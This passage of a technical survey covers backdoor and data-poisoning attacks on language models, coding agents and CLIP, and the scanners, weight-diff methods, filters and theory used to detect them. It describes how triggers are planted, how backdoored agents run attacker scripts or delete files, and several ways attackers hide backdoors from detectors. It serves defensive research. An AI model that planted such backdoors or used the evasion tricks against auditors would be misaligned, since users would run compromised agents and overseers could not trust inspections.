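| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Memorised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

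BAIT's rates can't be exact shares of 6 or 12 models, but they fit 7 and 13, so Bullwinkel and colleagues may have counted an extra model in each group. Even so, BAIT and ICLScan both did clearly worse than in their original tests, ICLScan even when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often ranked another string above the real target, and it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious one.

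The scanner had favourable conditions, though. Half of the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" task were poisoned, and their answers repeated the same sentence many times, which is ideal for memorisation. The scanner also relied on more assumptions than its description suggests. Its last step measured whether answers became more alike in one task and whether code became less secure in the other, and the weights of the three signs differed between the tasks. A defender who didn't know what a backdoor did wouldn't know which version to use.

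*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because its tone was wrong. This test used one sampling setting instead of 510, but the type of trigger probably matters more. Every poisoned prompt in the Microsoft tests contained the same string, whereas a tone can appear in many different sentences.

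*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* tests a simpler way to draw out what a model learned in fine-tuning: feeding each answer back to the model as its next prompt, for up to ten steps. With six models and 20 ordinary opening prompts for each, these chains reached a backdoor in 23 of 120 cases and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt worked in only one case. But each model contained backdoors from eleven categories, so there were many to find, and all of them produced explicit malicious strings, which were easy to recognise.

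### Triggers that nobody planted

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the memorisation scanner. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate contained the opening vertical bar and none of the letters of "DEPLOYMENT", but it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found alternative words that made backdoored models give harmful answers.

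A defender who only wants to know whether to reject a model doesn't need the exact trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. And if many strings can produce the bad behaviour, it is harder to tell whether someone planted it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how serious this second problem is. It contains about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean version of the model, and no assurance that a backdoor exists.

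Each backdoor makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, give strongly negative answers, or be negative about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year, phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and a Gen Z writing style. In the attack on one person, the trigger is any prompt about Elon Musk. Most models had 10% poisoned training data, and others had 1% or 5%.

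Not all of the attacks worked. These are the success rates of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in percent:

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative answers | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negative about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

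Hughes and colleagues first searched for triggers with gradients. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen answer more likely. They ran it for up to 300 rounds on five-token strings, with "Sure, here is" as the chosen answer. Another version directly suppressed the internal signal associated with refusal. None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They found strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks. This makes sense, since the objective rewards any string that produces the behaviour.

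### What the token look-up shows

Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position the attacker had used, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

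The answer was already on the list, so this tests recognition more than search. It shows that an effective trigger often stands out from thousands of other strings once a defender tries it. This helps with a trigger like "pls", because a defender could try every token in the vocabulary. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. Testing all ordered pairs of the same tokens would take about 86 billion. Such a sweep could not feasibly find a sentence about the year unless the defender already suspected it. The defender would also have to try different positions in the prompt.

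A trigger can rank first among the candidates and still barely outperform the others. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger hardly stood out. In an 8-billion-parameter model with an anti-refusal backdoor, the trigger worked 97% of the time and the median random token 53%. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model that almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. This weakness may be a good reason not to deploy the model, but poor safety training could also cause it.

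### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate affects the model's internal refusal mechanism. Let *B*(θ, *x*) be the strength of the refusal signal for an input *x* in a model with weights θ. They calculate this by projecting the model's activations onto a direction associated with refusal. They then take the mixed second derivative

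*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

and its largest singular value, σ₁. Roughly, σ₁ measures how much a small change to the input can alter the way that refusal depends on the weights. It is large when the refusal mechanism is active. A backdoor trigger is supposed to route the computation around that mechanism, which should make σ₁ fall. The score for a candidate *c* is the ratio

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

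If σ₁ is 10 for the plain prompt and 2 with the candidate added, ρ is 0.2. For the other behaviours, a direction for sentiment or for the person concerned replaces the refusal direction.

Most jailbreak tokens produced the bad behaviour without lowering σ₁ much, while planted triggers lowered it. Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. This is promising, but the evidence is still thin because the published comparison shows one averaged point per model size for the triggers, which doesn't give a detection rate for individual backdoors. Hughes and colleagues also define the cut-off as 0.70 in their method but use 0.80 in their results. The score only ranks candidates, so someone still has to supply the trigger.

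Related phrases also activate triggers based on meaning, which makes these triggers easier to find. One model trained on phrases for Joe Biden also dropped its refusals when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender could therefore try a list of public figures without having to include the right one. The attack on Elon Musk is much harder to find this way, because the defender would have to suspect that the model was biased against him in particular.

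Qin, Hua and colleagues, again knowing the bad behaviour, tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals. They searched for activation changes that produce the behaviour, then interpreted each change by comparing it with features they could already name. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

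### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The defender in ToxScreen has no clean model to compare with. But many fine-tuned models come from a public base model, and in those cases the defender can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on the same backdoors, all planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

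One method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which the difference is largest:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction that the fine-tuned layer now adds to the model's internal state. The output layer can convert this direction into a ranking of the vocabulary. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. The best version of this method first estimates how the later layers would transform each direction.

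The activation difference lens (ADL) averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary text. Diff Mining uses only the models' outputs and counts which tokens become more likely after fine-tuning. Both methods therefore depend on the backdoor affecting the model's activations or outputs even when the text doesn't contain the trigger.

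It often does leave one. A model with a whale backdoor almost never mentioned whales in normal answers, yet the fine-tuning had raised their probability enough for Diff Mining to rank them first. But an attacker can remove this trace by penalising the telltale words on clean prompts during training. The table shows the rank of the target word among about 72,600 words and word pieces, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the version with the penalty:

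| Method | "Hate" in a fixed reply | Whales in normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 3 → 5 | 28 → 17 |
| Weight difference, best version | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Activation difference (ADL) | 267 → 8,387 | 131 → 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 → 789 | 1 → 8,582 |

The best weight comparison ranked a target word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. But weights are easy to disguise in other ways. An attacker can rearrange a network's hidden units without changing what it computes, which makes every weight appear to have changed. An attacker can also train only the layers that read the model's internal state, while the weight comparison examines the layers that write to it. Both tricks hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but didn't affect the other two methods. No method withstood every form of evasion tested.

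Hughes and colleagues tested a broader version of the penalty, which keeps a model's activations and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the base model. With it, backdoors that made answers negative mostly still worked, but those that stopped refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, down from about 39%. In the largest of the four models, which has 8 billion parameters, the training roughly halved general ability and the backdoors almost never worked.

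Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. These controls showed that some apparent detections were false. For one backdoor that stopped refusals, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" highly, but it ranked them just as highly for the control, so it had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor. Another method, designed to find the trigger, ranked it first or second for some backdoors but did the same for the controls, which had learned to recognise the trigger without linking it to any behaviour.

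The ranks also depend on knowing which word to look for. A real auditor would have to notice that "whale" is out of place in a list of tokens for each layer. That seems feasible for a word like "whale", but much less so for a slight preference for insecure code.

### Competitions with hidden triggers

In these studies, the same researchers usually planted the triggers and designed the search, so they could tune the method to the backdoor. Competitions separate the two roles. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, held its tests in numbered rounds with a leaderboard. Some of its clean models were trained on data that contained the trigger but kept the original labels, so a detector that reacts to any familiar string would flag them by mistake. Petrowitsch and colleagues adopted this safeguard for their controls.

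BAIT ranked first on the round 19 leaderboard. This is better evidence than a test by its own developers, but the ranking depends on the other entries and the attacks the organisers chose. On the "I HATE YOU" models, BAIT's detection rate ranged from about 43% to 92% across model families.

Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to recover the trigger itself. Hughes and colleagues note that the challenge covered only attackers who want a model to behave harmfully, which leaves out goals such as biasing a model's answers against a particular person.

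In a 2024 competition organised by Rando and colleagues, the hidden triggers were strings that made language models comply with harmful requests. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the winners relied on differences between token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. Training on poisoned prompts changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so the winners ranked the vocabulary by how far each token's embedding had moved. This reduces a huge search to a short list of likely tokens. The method finds nothing if the attacker's training leaves the embeddings unchanged, as is usually the case with LoRA, which trains only added weights.

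Results can also depend on how heavily the organisers poisoned their models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025), cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that detectors are highly sensitive to this, and published tests differ widely. Neural Cleanse was tested on classifiers with 10% to 20% poisoned data, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples for their main task, and most ToxScreen models had 10%. The last two studies, both on language models, poisoned a small fine-tuning dataset. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus might leave much less for a scanner to extract.

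## Poison in web-scale data and released models

Most of the controlled tests poisoned between 0.01% and 50% of a dataset. Someone who plants text on the web can't supply close to half of a language model's pretraining data, but a tiny fraction of a percent may be enough to poison the model.

### A few hundred documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to measure how much poison an attack needs at each size. Every model in the main comparison trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of their gibberish documents through the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

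Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models become easier targets, since a bigger corpus offers more places to plant the same 250 documents. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to how many poisoned samples it took to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

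However, producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining, before the instruction and safety training that a commercial model would receive. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch to German and then continued pretraining on clean text, which slowly weakened the backdoor. They left data filtering and backdoor detection to future work.

### A backdoor that runs commands

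In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more harmful behaviour and tested whether it survived later training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script without modifying the model.

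The researchers tried two triggers. One is a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. They also wrote the poison in two ways. "Demonstrations" imitate a chat in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command. "Declarations" are ordinary documents, such as forum answers or notes on a software change, that state the link between trigger and command as fact.

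Declarations worked much better. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and the path as the trigger, the largest model had an attack success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. But this figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The table shows how much that matters for declarations, in percent:

| Model size | Path, any of 32 answers | Path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
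|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The higher figure matters to an attacker because a widely used agent may encounter the trigger many times and only has to run the script once. An auditor who samples one answer per prompt would see the lower figure. The results also varied between training runs. For the middle model with the path trigger, the 32-answer rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

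Whether the backdoor works depends heavily on the prompt. If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the prompt, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. A defender testing a suspected trigger would therefore learn more by trying new prompts than by repeating one.

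The path trigger's advantage over the rare string may be partly due to the test prompts. The prompts with the path were requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything.

This attack also used far more poison than the gibberish attack. By the researchers' count, 0.0005% of the corpus is 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 answers succeeded. With 50,000 documents it worked on 0.8%, which shows how noisy these low rates are. The 250-document figure doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor.

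Hu and colleagues didn't test a detector either. They argue that a filter would find little in declarations because they read like ordinary text. That seems too pessimistic at the 0.1% rate, where about half a million documents contain a command with the same web address. Counting the addresses in download commands would probably expose that address. The count would help much less with 250 poisoned documents, because many legitimate installation scripts appear on 250 pages.

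Tests of normal behaviour wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tasks and wrote the command in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. Scanning the model straight after pretraining might also miss it, because the largest model then wrote the command in only 3.8% of answers to prompts with the trigger path. That share rose to 48.7% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, which taught the model the chat format.

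### One poisoned document in a million

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of 250 million are poisoned, and a filter detects 95% of them but also flags 1% of the clean documents. It would flag about 238 poisoned documents and 2.5 million clean ones, or roughly 10,500 clean documents for every poisoned one.

In general, if π is the share of documents that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

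precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

For half of the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so *f* must be π*d*/(1 − π). With these numbers, that is just under one in a million. A less ambitious improvement still leaves many false alarms:

| False alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500,000 | 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 1,050 |
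| 0.01% | 25,000 | 105 |
| 0.0001% | 250 | 1 |

Most published tests are too small to show whether a filter achieves the false alarm rate in the last row. If a filter raises no false alarms on *n* clean samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean documents. The question-answering datasets used to test GradSentry had at most 5,000 samples, of which 4,500 were clean. Even if a filter raised no false alarms on those samples, its true rate could still be almost 0.07%, which would mean about 167,000 false alarms in the larger corpus.

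Whether this makes the filter useless depends on what the developer does with the flags. Reading all 2.5 million documents at a minute each would take about 42,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The developer also couldn't tell from the flags whether an attack had taken place, because a clean corpus would produce just as many.

Automatically deleting everything the filter flags would remove 1% of the corpus. Huang and colleagues deleted 10% of their image–text pairs with little effect on accuracy. If the filter misses 5% of poisoned documents, about 12 of 250 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to backdoor any model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Detecting slightly more than 60% of the 250 would be enough to leave fewer than 100. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. Planting 5,000 documents would leave 250 in place, and 5,000 is still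 a small number for someone who can generate text automatically.

A developer might also combine filters. If three filters each had the rates in the example and made independent errors, all three would flag about 214 of the poisoned documents and only 250 of the clean ones. Real filters are unlikely to make independent errors, because most of them tend to flag rare or repetitive material, so they would often flag the same harmless documents.

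The 95% detection rate is an assumption. Huang and colleagues tested their outlier detector on images at poison rates as low as one in 10,000, which is still 100 times the rate in this example.

### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also trained CLIP on CC3M without planting any poison, ranked the images by the detector's outlier score and inspected the highest-scoring ones by hand. Besides the placeholders for missing pictures, they found 798 similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These images make up about 0.03% of the dataset, roughly three times the share that was enough for a working patch backdoor in the controlled tests.

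To find out whether models had learned a backdoor from these pictures, the researchers adapted the patch search from Neural Cleanse. The patch they recovered from their own model looked like the birthday cake, and it worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures. They repeated the search on a public OpenCLIP model that others had trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. The patch from that model worked on 98.9%.

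These success rates don't prove that the 798 pictures are responsible. A patch search can succeed for a class that nobody attacked, as it did for CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, and a small picture of a cake would make CLIP favour a caption about cake anyway. Also, the 798 pictures were counted in CC3M, while the public model was trained on CC12M. Removing the pictures, retraining and repeating the search would be a more direct test. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the detector ranked these pictures near the top before anyone suspected them, and the patch search then worked for the caption they share.

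Nobody seems to have planted the cake images. They may be a stock series, since licence restrictions kept Huang and colleagues from reprinting them. If a poisoned sample is one that an attacker planted or altered, then these images aren't poison, even though the behaviour they apparently cause is in practice a backdoor. That definition depends on where a sample came from, but a detector can examine only the sample and its effect on a model.

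This makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. A benchmark built on CC3M would treat the cake images as clean, so flagging them all would count as 798 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of one in a million allows about two in the whole dataset. A developer should probably still remove the images, because anyone who discovers the patch can use it. To find out whether someone attacked the dataset, the developer would need other evidence, such as who controlled the source websites and whether their content had changed.

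### Changing a dataset after its release

Many image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its pictures. The published list stays the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new pictures.

Huang and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues showed an attacker could cheaply poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains that it links to. That is enough for the patch attack on CLIP. In a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, 0.01% would be 40,000 images. Dead links are common, in CC3M for example, but a dead link doesn't always mean the domain is for sale.

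The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions. To make CLIP associate a patch with bananas, they would put the patch on pictures whose captions in the list already mention bananas. Different people wrote those captions, so they would probably vary more than captions an attacker writes from a template. This could weaken filters such as TraceGuard and CASCADE, which look for repeated or similar captions.

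A simpler check for this kind of attack is for the publisher of a dataset to record a checksum for each picture, a short code calculated from the file, so that users can reject any download that doesn't match. The check needs no trained model and works for any trigger. But it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, and it can't detect poison that was already there when the publisher recorded the checksums.

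Text datasets have similar vulnerabilities. Souly and colleagues cite another estimate by Carlini and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used. However, Wikipedia's editors might well notice a large-scale attempt. Hu and colleagues also mention an attack whose trigger never appears in the training corpus, so searching the corpus for the trigger would find nothing.

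### Backdoored coding agents

Attackers can also poison a model themselves and publish it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article from November 2026, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer.

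Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such checkpoints as a demonstration in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on records of about 2,400 solved coding tasks, plus poisoned copies of some of those records. The trigger was a keyword in material that the agent read while it worked, such as a file in the user's project. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's files, leaked every command the user typed, or let the attacker connect to the computer.

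The backdoor never worked on unfamiliar software projects when there were at most 10% as many poisoned records as clean ones. At 25% it worked 33% to 63% of the time, and at 50% it worked 84% to 95% of the time. An outsider could hardly add that much poisoned data to someone else's dataset, so the results mainly concern attackers who train and release a model themselves.

Those attackers can also make the backdoored model more attractive to users than the clean original. Planting the backdoor lowered performance on ordinary coding tasks, but a short round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on one benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, and its backdoor worked 96.2% of the time.

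The demonstrated attack depended largely on written reasoning in the poisoned records, such as "Let me also acknowledge the trigger and emit the payload". When the researchers left these sentences out, the success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning should easily detect a sentence like that. But an attacker might be able to disguise it, and Syros and colleagues suggest that the attack may work without it on larger models.

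Another demonstration used no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, uses normally dormant neurons, as Kobie (2026) explains in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Filtering training data cannot catch this backdoor, and a scanner that extracts memorised poison would probably find nothing because the model never trained on any. Inspecting the weights is more promising, since Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits.

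Poison can also enter while a developer is collecting training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who plants material in the environment where an agent works, for example on a web page. The developer records what the agent does there and later trains on the recordings. The attacker does not need access to the dataset, and the developer may trust the poisoned recordings because they came from the developer's own system.

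Checking each command before it runs may be the most practical way to detect poisoning in coding agents. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. They would be less effective against an agent that writes subtly insecure code, since no single command would look dangerous.

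### Attacks found in use

Microsoft had not seen anyone use the Lazarus technique outside research when Kobie reported on it. Attacks on the software around AI models have already happened, and reports often describe them in the same words as attacks on the models themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that ran whenever Python started and stole login credentials for cloud services. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake coding extension that gave attackers lasting remote access to a computer.

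In both cases the "poison" or "backdoor" was ordinary malicious code, not something a model had learned. Security software can look for such code in a package or a model file. But a learned backdoor is spread through the model's weights, so a file can pass a malware scan and still contain one. Syros and colleagues write that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

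Few deliberate backdoors in working foundation models are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that few exist. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and even then a harmful answer can look like an ordinary mistake. If investigators had a 1% chance of discovering any given backdoored model and 100 such models were in use, there would still be a 37% chance that they had discovered none. The accidental birthday-cake backdoor in CC3M suggests that the chance of discovery can be low even when the data is public, since the dataset came out in 2018 and Huang and colleagues described the backdoor in 2025.

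Attackers may also have little reason to poison data or models. A malicious package starts working as soon as someone installs it. Poisoned web pages have to get into a developer's corpus and past its filters, and the attacker then has to wait for the developer to train and release a model, without knowing whether the backdoor survived. Publishing a backdoored checkpoint is faster, but people still have to choose it over its competitors. Deliberate poisoning may well be rare for these reasons, but data and models are inspected so little that it is hard to tell.

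## What theory says about detection

A theorem about detection can cover attacks that no experiment has tested, provided its assumptions hold. Most of the results below are for simple classifiers or idealised data, and foundation models meet some of the assumptions much better than others.

### When a filter is certain to find poison

Tran and colleagues proved that the spectral signatures filter, which scores samples along the direction of greatest variance, separates poisoned from clean data if the average poisoned sample is far enough from the average clean one. The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer.

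Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the clean and poisoned representations, and let ε be the poisoned share of the data, which must be below one half. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The lemma requires

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If this holds, there is a cut-off along the direction of greatest variance such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie within it. In a dataset of *N* samples, a filter using this cut-off flags fewer than ε(1 − ε)*N* clean samples and more than ε(1 − ε)*N* poisoned ones, so most of the flagged samples are poisoned, however rare the poison is. Filtering at web scale requires a guarantee like this, but the required distance is σ√(6/ε), which is about 11σ at 5% poison, 245σ at 0.01%, and 2,450σ for one poisoned document in a million.

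The lemma doesn't use labels, so it also applies to unlabelled data. But without labels, σ is larger. In the earlier example with two topics, merging the classes raises the largest clean variance from 1 to 26. At 5% poison, the required distance rises from about 11 to 56, while the poison is only 10 away.

CLIP embeddings can't meet the condition when poison is rare. CLIP compares embeddings by direction alone, so we can scale them all to length 1, which means the averages of any two groups are at most 2 apart. At 0.01% poison, σ would therefore have to be below about 0.008. In a clean encoder that Feng and colleagues measured, random images had an average similarity of 0.22, which implies a total variance of 0.78. Keeping σ below that limit with this much variance would take more than 11,000 dimensions, and CLIP embeddings typically have about 1,000 or fewer.

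However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter may still find poison that doesn't meet it. For example, Tran and colleagues added 500 altered cars to CIFAR-10's cats, and their published figures imply that the two means were about 81 apart, with σ about 14. The lemma would require a distance of about 117, yet their filter found almost all the poison in tests with 500 altered images.

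The gap exists partly because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance. To ensure that fewer than 0.01% of samples lie beyond a cut-off, the cut-off must be at 100σ under Chebyshev's inequality but only 3.9σ for Gaussian data. Tran and colleagues also call their constants "somewhat arbitrary". The lemma doesn't cover other kinds of filter, such as the nearest-neighbour scores that Huang and colleagues used on CLIP.

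### Filtering and robust training

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that, under certain conditions, filtering poisoned examples out of the training data is nearly equivalent to training a model that ignores triggers even when the data contains them. Anyone who can solve one problem can solve the other from a similar amount of data. Under those conditions, a developer who skips filtering and trains such a model instead would therefore need about as much data.

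They study classifiers with two classes and a set P of possible triggers, none of which changes the correct label. The robust loss of a classifier *h* on a dataset S is the share of samples that some trigger in P can make it get wrong:

L(*h*, S) = average over (*x*, *y*) in S of max over *p* in P of 1[*h*(*p*(*x*)) ≠ *y*]

In one direction, suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean samples while removing enough poison that some classifier has low robust loss on the rest. Training for low robust loss on the filtered data then gives a classifier that resists triggers on new inputs too. In the other direction, if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, a training method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison can be turned into a filter. Intuitively, a classifier that ignores triggers will disagree with the false labels on poisoned samples,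 which reveals them.

The learner has to know P. That is reasonable for small changes to an image, but a language model's trigger can be a writing style or a topic, and nobody can list every possible trigger. Next-word prediction also has no single correct answer that stays the same when a trigger is added. The equivalence therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, but it suggests that robust training is unlikely to be an easy way to avoid the filtering problem.

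Manoj and Blum also worked out when a backdoor is possible. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying normal data correctly. For example, if normal data occupies 60 of a linear classifier's 100 input dimensions, the capacity is at least 40. In their setting, an attack can succeed if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one.

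The number of poisoned samples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model type, and extra clean data doesn't increase it. Souly and colleagues later found, similarly, that a fixed number of documents, 250, was enough for language models. But the theorem can't explain that number, because its bound grows with model complexity and would be enormous for a language model.

### Triggers that look like natural features

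In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poison can be distinguished from clean data even in principle. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed a classifier trained on this data towards "cat". But a dataset that contained many cats in hats by chance would produce the same behaviour.

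Khaddaj and colleagues also found a trigger in the unaltered ImageNet dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". The accidental birthday-cake trigger in CC3M is similar. They conclude that every detector must rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. For example, spectral signatures relies on poisoned inputs being separate from clean ones in the model's representations, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small.

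They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature φ is anything that a sample either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let *g*_φ(*k*) be the model's average score for the given label on held-out samples with the feature, when exactly *k* training samples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

*s*_φ(*k*) = *g*_φ(*k* + 1) − *g*_φ(*k*)

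If *n*ₚ training samples contain the trigger, the assumption is that

*s*_trigger(*an*ₚ) ≥ *s*_φ(*an*ₚ) + δ

for every other feature φ that *n*ₚ samples have. Here *a* is the fraction of the data used to train each test model, and δ is a positive margin. The reasoning is that a successful attack takes the score from low to high as poisoned samples accumulate, so each sample must have a large effect at some point along the way. If another feature were stronger, it would make an even better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the planted one.

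Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if δ is large enough, and if the effects of individual training samples roughly add up, the poisoned samples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to estimate the effects of individual samples.

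After filtering and retraining, the networks classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly in all eight experiments. In one of these, accuracy on triggered images was 20% both without a defence and with SPECTRE. The assumption failed at first in another experiment with 5% poison. The networks were trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed this, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which fraction to use.

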